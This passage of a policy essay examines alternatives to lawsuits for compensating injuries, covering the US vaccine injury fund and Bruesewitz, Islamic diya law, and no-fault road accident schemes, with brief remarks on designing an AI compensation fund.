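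If the family had won, the fund would have paid for Hannah's medical care, special education and lost earning capacity, plus up to $250,000 for her pain and suffering. Injury awards have no other cap, according to an overview by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), the part of HHS that runs the programme. The award for a death is fixed at $250,000. The fund also pays the lawyers in unsuccessful cases if the claim was not frivolous, and it paid $126,800 in fees and costs for the Bruesewitzes' petition.

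Claimants can accept the court's judgment and give up any ordinary suit, or reject it and sue the manufacturer. Government records cited in *Bruesewitz* show that 99.8% of successful claimants accepted. Hannah's parents rejected the judgment and in October 2005 sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

### Claims and payments up to August 2026

People had filed about 30,100 petitions by 1 August 2026, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The programme had compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360. It had paid claimants $5.02bn, an average of about $378,000 each, and their lawyers about $650m. Claimants' legal costs were therefore about 13 cents per dollar of compensation. Shavell's estimate for ordinary liability was a dollar or more, although the 13 cents excludes the cost of the court and the government's lawyers.

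More than 4,300 of the dismissals came in 2011 and 2012, after special masters rejected the theory behind about 5,000 claims that vaccines cause autism. Recent claims have succeeded far more often. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, 85% of which led to payment. Adults filed 94% of the new petitions in that period. The fund was originally for children, but most petitions have concerned influenza vaccine since it was added in 2005.

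A payment does not establish that the vaccine caused the injury. Among compensated petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, 59% ended in a settlement in which HHS had not accepted causation. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses in those years and the programme compensated 11,050 petitions, or about two per million doses. HRSA's summary puts the rate at about one per million.

### What a safer vaccine saves its manufacturer

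An excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented pays for the fund, so a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. The rate does not depend on how many injuries a manufacturer's product has caused. If a redesign prevented 100 compensated injuries a year, the fund would save about $38m annually at the average award, but the manufacturer would owe the same tax. It may not even bear the tax, since the price charged to purchasers includes it.

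Manufacturers still have other reasons to care about safety. Bad publicity can reduce sales, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can revoke the licence of an unsafe vaccine. Injured people who have been through the programme can also sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning. A manufacturer that followed federal rules has a defence in warning cases, but loses it if there is clear and convincing evidence that it was negligent or deliberately withheld information.

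These rules give a company more reason to disclose dangers it knows about than to look for new ones. A manufacturer that runs an extra study and finds a rare reaction may have to change its warnings and lose sales. If it doesn't run the study, the fund pays for the injuries.

### The dispute over design

The Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. Courts disagreed about whether this ruled out suits over a vaccine's design. Georgia's highest court allowed some of these suits in 2008, but the US Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz*, by six votes to two, that the Act bars all of them.

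Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied mainly on the Act's text. He reasoned that a different design could always avoid a given side effect, so "unavoidable" would mean nothing if courts could consider other designs. American law also recognises three kinds of product defect, in manufacture, warnings and design, and the Act mentions only the first two. The FDA has more than 90 regulations on vaccine manufacturing, including plumbing, but neither they nor the Act explains how to compare designs, so a jury would have to decide for itself whether a company should have used a design sold only abroad, or one that existed only in a laboratory. Scalia also argued that Congress could hardly have expected to bring manufacturers back by taxing their vaccines while leaving the companies open to design-defect suits, the most speculative kind.

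The majority also listed public measures that substitute for lawsuits. HHS must promote vaccines with fewer and milder side effects. Manufacturers and healthcare providers must report adverse reactions, and officials monitor safety with the help of eight managed-care organisations. Justice Stephen Breyer added that most design-defect suits would come from people whose claims the programme had already rejected, so juries would often be overruling experts.

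Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have let manufacturers escape liability only if no feasible design could have prevented the injury without compromising the vaccine's cost or usefulness. The majority replied that nobody could know how much extra cost or lost effectiveness would be too much. She objected mainly that no federal law requires a company to improve a vaccine once it has a licence. The FDA judges the designs that companies submit and cannot revoke a licence merely because a better design has become possible. Most routine childhood vaccines have only one or two manufacturers, so competition also puts little pressure on companies to improve them. She doubted that design suits would bankrupt the industry, since decades of similar suits over prescription drugs had not caused shortages.

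The majority had good reasons to doubt that juries could choose between vaccine designs, but it did not really answer Sotomayor's point about incentives. Almost all the measures it listed help officials find harm or encourage research, and none obliges a manufacturer to look for a safer design. The majority considered her doubts about innovation questionable and irrelevant to the meaning of the statute.

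### Replacing the whole-cell pertussis vaccine

The pertussis part of DTP contained whole killed bacteria, which often caused fever and sometimes seizures. Acellular vaccines contain only a few purified proteins and cause fewer of these reactions. Public concern about the whole-cell vaccine grew from reports by doctors and parents, and governments paid for much of the search for a replacement. Japan suspended whole-cell vaccination in 1975 after two infants died. Yuji Sato of Japan's National Institute of Health developed an acellular vaccine that the country began to use in 1981.

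American companies brought similar vaccines to the United States, using components made in Japan. The FDA licensed the first in 1991, but only for a child's fourth and fifth doses, so it was not an approved option for Hannah Bruesewitz the following year. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then paid for large trials in Italy and Sweden. In both, the acellular vaccines protected infants better than an American whole-cell vaccine and had fewer side effects. The FDA approved an acellular vaccine for infants in 1996. In 1998, Wyeth stopped making Lederle's whole-cell vaccine, which dated from 1948.

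Liability did put pressure on manufacturers before the Act. According to a 1985 Cato Institute article, a jury awarded $1.3m in 1984 on the argument that the country should have been using a different vaccine that Eli Lilly had once made. But most American manufacturers responded to the lawsuits by leaving the market. The switch to acellular vaccines came after the Act had moved most claims to the fund, which counts against the view that only lawsuits can produce a safer design. The timing does not show that immunity was harmless, because the key invention predated the Act and American infants got the new vaccine fifteen years after Japanese children. Manufacturers in the 1990s also could not be sure they were safe from suits over vaccine design, because the Supreme Court did not settle the question until 2011.

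Many of the lawsuits may also have concerned injuries the vaccine did not cause. In 2006 Australian researchers tested 14 patients whose severe epilepsy and brain damage had been blamed on vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. The acellular vaccine also has a drawback, because its protection fades faster. Damages based on mistaken beliefs about causation can push a company towards the design easiest to defend in court, even if another would protect more children.

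### RotaShield

RotaShield was the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Wyeth's vaccine division began selling it in 1998. In trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo. The difference could have been due to chance. The risk turned out to be about one in 10,000, so trials of that size would be expected to produce only about one extra case.

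Because of those five cases, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) watched for intussusception in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a public database to which anyone can report a suspected reaction. By early July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the system had received 15 reports. About that many infants would have developed the condition by coincidence in the week after a dose, so the count alone did not show that the vaccine was causing it. But doctors usually report only a fraction of cases, and most of the reported cases had occurred within days of the first dose.

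The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month and organised a study in 19 states, comparing 429 infants who had developed intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The risk of intussusception was more than 20 times its normal level 3 to 14 days after the first dose. Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, about fourteen months after its approval.

Wyeth's trials had given the first hint of the danger, but public agencies paid for the work that confirmed it. Liability seems to have played little part. The compensation programme had covered rotavirus vaccines since October 1998, so families had to claim from the fund before they could sue. Wyeth lost a new product, which gave its competitors a strong reason to test theirs more thoroughly. A company will pay for expensive safety trials if regulators will not let it sell the product otherwise. Before approval, Merck and GlaxoSmithKline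 each enrolled more than 60,000 infants in trials of their own rotavirus vaccines, enough to look for a similar risk.

Later monitoring found that the newer rotavirus vaccines also carry a risk of intussusception, though a smaller one. Some studies cited in the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) estimate that these vaccines prevent 128 to 1,142 rotavirus hospital admissions for every intussusception admission they cause.

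### Surveillance as a substitute for lawsuits

The only study here that compares vaccine safety before and after the reform supports the majority's side. In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010) found that the programme reduced vaccine prices without affecting safety. They argue that liability may add little when companies already have to meet the FDA's requirements. But the reform reached the whole country at once and also introduced new reporting duties, so the effect of reduced liability is hard to separate from that of other changes. The finding also concerns the safety of vaccines in use, not whether manufacturers would have developed better ones. No study appears to have isolated the reform's effect on the search for safer designs.

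Public surveillance worked for RotaShield partly because the harm was easy to trace. Medical records showed who had received the vaccine and when, and the injury was recognisable and appeared within weeks. A similar programme for AI would need some equivalent of those records. Surveillance also depends on early injuries to reveal a danger, so although it can find a flaw that harms one infant in 10,000, it would come too late for a flaw that causes a catastrophe the first time it does harm.

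Governments can neglect or redirect surveillance and research. Congress created the Task Force on Safer Childhood Vaccines to help HHS fulfill its duty to promote safer vaccines, but the group was inactive when the Supreme Court relied on that duty in 2011. HHS revived it in August 2025 after 27 years (Townhall, 2025). The task force will make recommendations on vaccines with fewer side effects and on better reporting, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

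HHS officials wrote in a January 2026 assessment that "manufacturers have inadequate incentives to study vaccine adverse effects." The Congressional Research Service reports that the officials also considered existing surveillance limited. The assessment is contested and was written to justify weaker recommendations for several childhood vaccines. A federal court suspended the new recommendations in March 2026. Weaker recommendations could eventually affect the fund, because a vaccine normally needs a CDC recommendation, a tax approved by Congress and an HHS regulation before the programme covers it.

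*HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes measures that HHS announced in October 2026 under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent vaccine sceptic. They include a new clinic at NIH, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. The payments should increase the number of reports, but as with RotaShield, investigators would still need to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people to learn which reports reflect a real danger.

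### Vaccines for a pandemic

Congress went further for vaccines and drugs used in a public health emergency. The 2005 Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act lets HHS designate a product as a "covered countermeasure", which makes its manufacturer immune from nearly all claims for loss, including claims about design. The main exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The law covers COVID-19 vaccines.

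Injured people can apply instead to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which uses money from Congress rather than a tax on manufacturers. HHS decides the claims, and courts cannot review its decisions. Applicants must generally apply within a year of receiving the product, and the programme pays nothing for pain and suffering or lawyers. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the programme had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004 by 1 June 2026. It had found 149 eligible, fewer than 2% of those decided, and paid 90. Some rejected applicants had not supplied the required medical records, so the low rate does not show how many injuries were genuine.

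Manufacturers of these products pay neither damages nor a levy, so the search for rare side effects depends even more on regulators. In April 2021, American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses. The reports came through public surveillance systems, as they had with RotaShield.

HHS was preparing an injury table for COVID-19 vaccines by July 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* (2026). A bill drafted the same month, the *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026), would let people injured by these vaccines claim from the main programme. Either change could make compensation easier to get, but a table alone would not make a manufacturer's costs depend on how safe its vaccine is.

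## Diya, the fixed payment for death and injury in Islamic law

Diya, often translated as blood money, is the payment Islamic law requires for a death or injury when the victim's side cannot demand physical retaliation or chooses not to. Diya fixes the amount owed for each injury, whereas the American vaccine table is used only to decide what caused an injury. Whether someone must pay without being at fault depends on how directly they caused the harm. For accidental deaths, classical law spreads the payment across the killer's relatives or another group. Several countries, including Iran, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, still use versions of these rules.

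### The tariff

The full diya for a death is 100 female camels. *Economics of Liability* (Kahf, 2000) reports that jurists of every school also accept 1,000 gold dinars. Payments for listed injuries are fractions of the full diya.

| Loss | Share of full diya | Camels |
|---|---|---|
| Life, a sense such as sight, the nose or the tongue | 100% | 100 |
| One eye or one hand | 50% | 50 |
| One eyelid | 25% | 25 |
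| One finger or toe | 10% | 10 |
| One tooth | 5% | 5 |

A victim who loses two fingers can therefore claim 20 camels. The payments add up, so someone who loses the nose, one ear and two eyelids can claim 200 camels, twice the payment for a death. If an injury is not on the list, a judge consults experts and sets the payment as a share of the full diya, an assessment jurists call hukuma.

Under the diya tariff, a merchant and a labourer receive the same ten camels for a lost finger, whereas in New York the compensation depends on the worker's wage. Some modern texts allow further claims. For example, a 1984 draft law for the Arab League countries also lets victims claim medical costs and earnings they had already secured, but not income they might have earned later.

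Kahf argues that the tariff helps producers plan, because a company that can estimate how often its product will injure people can work out what it will owe. The sums were originally large. Kahf estimates that labourers in the Prophet Muhammad's Medina earned about one silver dirham a day, and 100 camels were worth 10,000 dirhams, or roughly 27 years' wages. That was several times what bereaved families received under early American workers' compensation laws.

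Kahf also writes that the amount is the same whatever the victim's sex or religion. But according to Peters (2005), in *Crime and Punishment in Islamic Law*, a person's monetary value under classical doctrine depended on sex, religion and whether the person was free or a slave. Iranian law still sets a woman's diya at half a man's.

### Intentional, quasi-intentional and accidental killing

A family can demand the killer's execution only if the killing was intentional. In the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools of law, a killing is intentional if the killer intended both the act and the death. It is quasi-intentional if the killer intended only the act, as when someone throws a pebble at another person in jest and that person dies. It is accidental if the killer intended neither, as when a hunter aims at an animal and hits a person. Quasi-intentional killing carries an increased diya, but the Maliki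 school does not recognise the category.

Jurists doubted that courts could know a killer's intent, so they judged it by the weapon. Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school, counted killing with fire or a sharp weapon as intentional, but treated drowning and poisoning as quasi-intentional. Shafi'i, Hanbali and Shia jurists allow the family of someone killed intentionally to insist on money instead of execution, while Hanafi and Maliki jurists require the killer's consent.

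After an accidental killing, the victim's family can claim diya without proving negligence. A man whose felled tree hits a passer-by is liable, and so is a mother who rolls over in her sleep and smothers her baby.

### Direct and indirect harm

This liability without fault applies to people who cause harm directly. Someone who merely creates the conditions for an accident owes diya only if the act was wrongful, which jurists call transgression. In the classic example, a man dies after falling into a well. The digger owes diya if the well was on a public road or another person's land, but not if it was on the digger's own land.

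The Mejelle, the Ottoman Empire's code of Hanafi civil law from 1869, contains the same distinction. Under article 92, a person who directly causes a loss must make it good, even if the loss was unintended. Under article 93, a person who indirectly causes a loss is liable only if they acted intentionally. Article 924 is broader and requires only that the person acted without justification, for example by digging a well in the highway without permission. If somebody else then drives an animal into the well, article 90 makes that person liable instead of the digger.

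These articles concern property, and the Mejelle does not cover injuries to people, as the Iraq Legal Education Initiative's *The Law of Civil Responsibility* (2018) notes. Its principles still shaped Iraq's Civil Code of 1951. Article 202 of that code requires anyone who injures another person to pay damages and does not mention fault.

Liability for diya is therefore partly strict and partly fault-based, and the fault-based rule usually applies to manufacturers. If a car hits a pedestrian because its brakes failed, the driver is the direct cause and the manufacturer an indirect one. Kahf holds the driver liable even if the car was completely out of control. The manufacturer generally pays only if it neglected the safety measures that were standard at the time. There are exceptions, such as when the indirect cause contributed most to the harm or when the direct cause cannot be made to pay.

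Kahf adds that a manufacturer owes nothing for a remote risk unless it knew about the risk. This rule gives a company a reason not to investigate, as does negligence judged by what the injurer actually knew.

The Mejelle's rule on collapsing walls has a similar effect. An owner whose wall falls and damages a neighbour's house pays only if someone living in that house had warned the owner and the owner then had enough time to knock the wall down. This gives the neighbours good reason to look for cracks but gives the owner very little.

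Other rules do encourage people to find out about risks. Kahf cites jurists who held a governor liable when his summons frightened a woman into a miscarriage, because he should have checked whether she was pregnant. Jurists treated any injury from a weapon or an untamed ox as evidence that the person handling it had been negligent. An unlicensed doctor had to pay for every injury, while a licensed one paid only for errors and lack of care.

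In an example from Peters, a man takes a child to a plague-stricken city without the father's permission. If the child dies of plague, the man owes diya even if he didn't know about the epidemic. People who act without permission are liable even for harm from risks they didn't know about, so they have a reason to look for those risks first.

### The group that pays

After an accidental killing, the diya is usually paid by the killer's 'aqila, a group whose members share liability for deaths and injuries that any of them causes. *Collective liability in Islam* (Tsafrir, 2020) traces the 'aqila to pre-Islamic Arabia. Muslim jurists had to reconcile it with the religious principle that people answer only for their own acts. Tsafrir explains that one solution was to make intentional killers pay alone.

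The 'aqila was originally the killer's family or tribe, but many jurists also include neighbours and colleagues. It helps solve the judgment-proof problem, because few individuals could pay 100 camels. If the group cannot pay either, the government pays as a last resort.

Sharing the payment gives each member less reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs a man half a camel and lowers the chance that he will accidentally kill someone by one percentage point. It saves one camel in expected diya, so he would take it if he had to pay alone. If he belongs to a group of 50 that shares payments equally, his own expected saving is only a fiftieth of a camel, so he has no financial reason to take the precaution.

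The group would still gain half a camel if he took the precaution, so it has a reason to watch and pressure him, as some modern mutual insurers do with their members. But a relative who does the watching bears all the effort and receives only a fiftieth of the saving. The arrangement is more likely to work if the group has a leader with a larger stake. *The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi and Dari Mattiacci, 2003) describes early clans in which the chief controlled the common property and therefore had a reason to limit what the clan paid out. In its model, individual incentives weaken as the group becomes larger and richer, and the paper suggests that this is why societies moved towards individual responsibility.

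Some of the burden stays with the killer, who must personally perform a religious penance. The Quran prescribes freeing a slave or, failing that, fasting for two months. Kahf describes the fast as a way to make the killer more careful in future.

Muslim scholars disagree about what should replace the tribe today. Some propose professional associations or trade unions. Kahf prefers cooperative insurance for people who face similar liabilities, and suggests that governments could require membership for risky business. Each producer would have a stake in the safety of the others. If the cooperative used experience rating, members would have more reason to take care themselves but less reason to monitor one another. With perfect rating, Kahf notes, each producer would in effect pay only for its own accidents.

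### Fixed payments in other early legal systems

Many other early societies also used blood money. Richard Posner argued in *A Theory of Primitive Society* (1980) that fixed payments and liability without fault suited societies in which information was hard to obtain. A tribal assembly could confirm that someone had lost a finger more easily than it could judge how careful the person who caused the injury had been.

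Parisi (2000), in *The Genesis of Liability in Ancient Law*, describes a gradual change from retaliation to compensation. At first, victims' families took whatever revenge they chose. Rules such as "an eye for an eye" then limited revenge to the harm suffered. Later, wrongdoers could pay to avoid retaliation, and eventually the law fixed the amount.

This literature contains little evidence on whether fixed payments prevented accidents, because it relies mainly on religious texts, legal codes and anthropologists' reports, none of which include accident rates. Prevention may not have been the main purpose of the payments. Parisi and Dari Mattiacci argue that early liability rules served largely to stop feuds between clans, and that a trial about someone's intentions could have made a feud worse. No payment was due when someone harmed a member of their own clan, so blood money gave people no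 incentive to take care around those they lived with.

Zdybel's *Coexistence of Retribution and Compensation in Early Law* notes that revenge and payment could coexist for long periods, with revenge more common between socially distant groups. The sequence from revenge to payment is therefore also too simple. Islamic law still contains both. Ahmad (2020) points out that it mixes deterrence with retribution and the rights of victims, so economic reasoning can explain only part of it.

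### Diya in Iran, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia

Iran's head of the judiciary sets the full diya every year. It rose from 4.8 billion rials in 2021 to 16 billion in 2025, according to notices from the Tehran firm Nouraei & M. Mostafavi Law Offices, including *Diya (blood money) applicable in the current Iranian year 1404* (2025). In March 2026 it reached 21 billion rials, or about €10,700, according to Iran Human Rights' *Azad Shushtari Hanged for Inability to Pay Bloody Money in Murder Case*. The diya for each finger is a tenth of the full amount, so the payment for losing two fingers would be about €2,140.

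The official figure does not limit what families can demand after an intentional killing. The family of Azad Shushtari's victim asked for nearly three times as much, and Iran executed him after his own family could raise only two-thirds of the sum demanded.

Iranian law requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer pays the diya for road accidents. The insurer can reclaim the money from a driver who was drunk or unlicensed. Other drivers pay for a higher diya mainly through their premiums, so it encourages them to take care only to the extent that insurers charge careless drivers more.

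Iran has also reduced the inequalities in what victims receive. Its 2013 penal code gives members of recognised religious minorities the same diya as Muslims. It keeps a woman's diya at half a man's, but a public fund pays the difference. Motor insurers must pay equal amounts for men and women. In other cases, a woman's family can receive the full sum, but the person who killed her still owes only half, so injurers have a weaker financial incentive to avoid harming women than men.

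Pakistan bases diya on the price of silver. For the 2025–26 financial year, the government set it at 9,828,670 rupees, about $35,000, according to ProPakistani's *Government Announces New Amount for Blood Money* (2025). That was the price of 30,630 grams of silver, close to the weight of the classical 10,000 dirhams. The payment therefore changes with the silver market even when the harm is the same.

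The classical diya of 1,000 dinars contained 4,250 grams of gold and was worth the same as 10,000 silver dirhams when one dinar bought ten dirhams. In 2025 gold cost roughly 80 times as much as silver by weight. At that ratio, a legislature that chose gold would set a payment worth about eleven times the silver one.

Saudi Arabia sets diya as a fixed sum in riyals. In 2000, Kahf reported a figure of 100,000 riyals (about $27,000), and the kingdom raised the payment for accidental deaths to 300,000 riyals in 2011. A fixed sum is easy to insure, but inflation reduces its value until the authorities revise it.

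No published study appears to have tested whether higher diya makes people more careful or reduces road deaths. The closest work, *Road traffic mortality in Iran*, examined fuel prices and traffic fines instead. Deaths fell when the government raised fuel prices, but higher fines were effective in only a few provinces.

Iran's annual increases in diya would be hard to study, because they apply to the whole country at once and partly offset inflation. A better test would use the four sacred lunar months, when Iranian law adds a third to the diya for deaths. These months move through the solar year, so researchers could separate the effect of the higher payment from that of the seasons. They might still find no change among drivers, because compulsory insurance covers the higher amount.

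## No-fault accident schemes in New Zealand, Quebec and the US states

There are no accident statistics from the time of the early compensation laws, but governments have counted road deaths for decades. In the 1970s, New Zealand, Quebec and several US states ended or restricted negligence suits over injuries. Economists have since compared road deaths with and without these changes. These comparisons are the closest anyone has come to measuring how much more careful the threat of a lawsuit makes people.

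### Three designs

A royal commission told New Zealand's government in 1967 that negligence suits were slow and wasteful, and that their outcomes depended partly on luck. It also doubted that liability made people careful, since insurers usually paid the damages. Since 1974 the country has compensated everyone injured in an accident, at home, at work or on the road, and has barred nearly all suits for the same injuries.

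Quebec's scheme, which began in March 1978, covers only road accidents. O'Connell and Tenser describe its compensation as "prompt and relatively unlimited" in *North America's Most Ambitious No-Fault Law*. The American laws, which sixteen states adopted between 1971 and 1976, are more limited. A driver's own insurer pays medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, and the victim can sue the other driver only if the injury passes a threshold. Some states set the threshold as a dollar amount of medical bills, while others, such as Michigan, describe the injuries that qualify.

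| | New Zealand | Quebec | US no-fault states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries covered | All accidents | Road accidents | Road accidents |
| Suits for injury | Almost none | None | Above a threshold |
| Who pays victims | Public fund | Public fund | Victim's own insurer |
| Charge to drivers | Ignores driving record | Same for everyone until 1992 | Usually varies with risk |

Researchers disagree about how much liability the American laws removed. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, found that modest thresholds for suing halved the number of successful claimants and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants. They found little evidence that victims inflated their medical bills to sue. Hager (1998), in *No-Fault Drives Again*, is more sceptical, noting that the average number of medical visits per claim rose from 13 to 30 when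 Massachusetts raised its threshold from $500 to $2,000 in 1988.

American no-fault laws removed liability for minor injuries but kept it for the most serious ones. In every no-fault state, the family of someone killed on the road can sue, because a death always passes the threshold for a lawsuit. Researchers still use deaths to measure whether the laws made drivers less careful, partly because a careless driver cannot control how severe an accident will be.

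### Road deaths in the American states

In 1982 the economist Elisabeth Landes published an early and much-disputed estimate of how no-fault laws affected traffic deaths. Using data from 1967 to 1976 and controlling for each state's population and for lasting differences between states and years, she found that deaths rose more where the threshold for suing was stricter. The increase was 10% in a state that required $1,500 of medical bills before a victim could sue. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety objected that she had left out changes in drinking ages, motorcycle helmet laws and speed limits, and they also criticized her statistics. When they repeated the analysis with more years of data, the increase disappeared.

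Using a simpler method, the US Department of Transportation's *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance* (Gallo, 1984) compared accident rates before and after sixteen states adopted no-fault insurance with rates in the other 34 states over the same years. The two groups differed by less than 1% for fatal accidents. But the test could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 7%, so it could easily have missed an increase of 5% or 6%.

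David Loughran also found no effect in RAND's *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001). He compared changes in death rates in the same sixteen adopting states with changes elsewhere from 1967 to 1989. He found no link between no-fault laws and drivers' negligence either. His method assumes that the two groups of states would have followed the same trend without the new laws. That is uncertain for the 1970s, when an oil crisis and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour probably affected rural and urban states differently.

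States may also have adopted no-fault because they already had many accidents. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, allowed for this by modelling each state's decision to adopt. Using data for all states from 1968 to 1994, they found higher death rates under no-fault. The increase was 13% to 14% when they compared states with and without such a law, but about 7% when they used the share of victims each law barred from suing.

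Their estimates depend heavily on what they held constant. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine, reports the figures from an earlier version that covered 1982 to 1994. The fatal accident rate was 15% lower in no-fault states than in the rest. An increase of 5.5% to 9.9% appeared only after the researchers controlled for factors such as alcohol consumption, speeding, dangerous rural roads and emergency medical care. If no-fault makes people drive faster, controlling for speeding removes part of its effect from the estimate.

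### Compulsory insurance

Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time. Insurance can also make drivers less careful, because an insured driver risks little more than a higher premium.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, isolated the effect of restricting lawsuits by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed negligence suits. Their data covered the fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Restricting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year if it applied to the whole country. The increase was greater where the threshold for suing was higher, as one would expect if the loss of liability was the cause. The estimate based on only the few years before and after each change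 in the law was smaller and could have been due to chance.

Cohen and Dehejia estimated the effect of compulsory insurance using only places without no-fault laws. Making insurance compulsory cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, and they estimated that each point of that drop raised deaths by 2%. On those figures, compulsory insurance would add about 5% to road deaths, almost as much as the 6% they estimated for no-fault. Researchers who treat the two laws as one could therefore attribute deaths caused by compulsory insurance to no-fault. The 2% estimate is less certain than the 6%, because the compulsory insurance laws had no clear overall effect on deaths in the same data. Cohen and Dehejia suggest this is because people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once it was illegal.

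A later study, *On the Road Again*, supports the idea that insurance matters. It found that between 1982 and 2006, American states that raised the minimum cover drivers had to buy tended to have higher death rates.

### Flat premiums in Quebec and New Zealand

Quebec abolished injury suits completely, so its experience should be a stronger test than the American laws. Rose Anne Devlin compared Quebec with Ontario from 1966 to 1984 and estimated that the reform raised fatal accidents by 9.6%. Marc Gaudry used a detailed model of road use and accidents and put the increase in deaths at 7%. His *Measuring the Effects of the 1978 Quebec Automobile Insurance Act* (1986) put the increase in injuries at 26.8%.

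The reform also changed the price of injury cover. Before 1978 private insurers had charged young men much more than other drivers because they were a higher risk. In California in 1980, for example, teenagers made up 7% of drivers but were involved in nearly 17% of injury accidents. Quebec's new public insurer charged everyone the same premium, which made driving cheaper for the most dangerous drivers, and Gaudry attributed the extra deaths mainly to this. Devlin thought that drivers had also become less careful because the scheme would pay for injuries they brought on themselves. Hager finds that implausible, since few people would risk their own bodies for compensation, and points out that Devlin lacked reliable figures for the distance people drove.

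If the extra deaths came from extra driving, the reform changed how much people drove rather than how carefully. Hager argues that cheaper driving should then count as a benefit of no-fault. But under a flat premium, as under a flat levy, some of the extra trips may be worth less than the harm they cause.

Later Canadian reforms provide some further evidence. Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, studied seven provinces over about thirty years, four with no-fault schemes and three that had kept negligence suits. Fatal accidents rose by 6.3% in Quebec and Manitoba, which had abolished injury suits, and by 4.1% in Saskatchewan. Ontario, which still let seriously injured people sue, showed no clear change. It also left insurance to private companies, while the other three no-fault provinces had public insurers, so either the lawsuits or the way insurers set premiums could explain the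 difference.

Quebec offers more direct evidence about premiums. In 1992, its public insurer began to base them on drivers' demerit points for traffic offences. *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l'assurance automobile* (Dionne and Vanasse, 1997) found that offences and accidents fell, although drivers were still immune from injury suits. The new prices applied across the province, so other changes in the same years may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a no-fault scheme can recover some of the lost incentive through its premiums.

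Demerit points are also a better guide than claims to how carefully someone drives, because careless drivers run red lights and speed far more often than they injure anyone. Dionne and Vanasse found that the points a driver collected over two years were a good predictor of accidents in the next two. An AI fund could similarly base its levies on breaches of safety rules, which would be more frequent than serious accidents. That would reward developers for following the rules, but not for finding flaws that no rule yet covers.

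New Zealand's results are harder to interpret. Craig Brown found that road deaths fell after 1974, and that convictions for speeding and for reckless driving unrelated to alcohol did not rise. But the country had also tightened its laws on seat belts, motorcycle helmets and drunk driving, and the oil crises reduced traffic, so the fall does not show that ending lawsuits was harmless. Ian McEwin compared New Zealand and the Australian states and territories from 1970 to 1981, including the Northern Territory, which adopted a similar motor scheme in 1979, and estimated that no-fault raised deaths by 16%. His estimate is based on only two places that adopted no-fault, and both charged flat premiums.

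### Why the estimates differ

Studies often use the term no-fault for different laws. Thirteen American jurisdictions at some point had add-on laws, which give injured drivers no-fault benefits without limiting their right to sue. Hager includes these laws when he counts 26 no-fault states, while Gallo counts 16. Add-on laws don't remove any liability, so including them would make no-fault look safer than it is. Even among laws that restrict lawsuits, the share of victims who could not sue ranged from 48% in Massachusetts to 79% in Hawaii.

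The effect is also small compared with everything else that changes road deaths. The threat of a lawsuit is probably not a major reason to drive carefully. Drivers also fear injury to themselves and their passengers, and the police can fine them, take away their licences or prosecute them. No-fault changed none of this. Insurance had already weakened the threat of lawsuits, so abolishing them reduced the incentive to drive carefully by less than it might seem. However, Frank Sloan and colleagues estimated that barring a quarter of claims raised deaths among drivers over 21 by 18%, which is hard to explain if the threat was so weak.

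Ending or restricting negligence suits probably raised road deaths somewhat. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate of 6% is the best guide for the American laws because it separates their effect from that of compulsory insurance, but the data are also consistent with a much smaller effect. The larger figures from Quebec and New Zealand include the effect of flat premiums.

### Employers and hospitals in New Zealand

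New Zealand has had to encourage safety in other ways. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that runs the scheme, collects levies from employers for work injuries. It used experience rating in the 1990s, dropped it, and brought it back in 2011, with a simpler discount or surcharge for small firms. Doctors and other health workers usually send claims directly to ACC, so employers can't hide injuries as easily as they could in a system that relies on their own reports.

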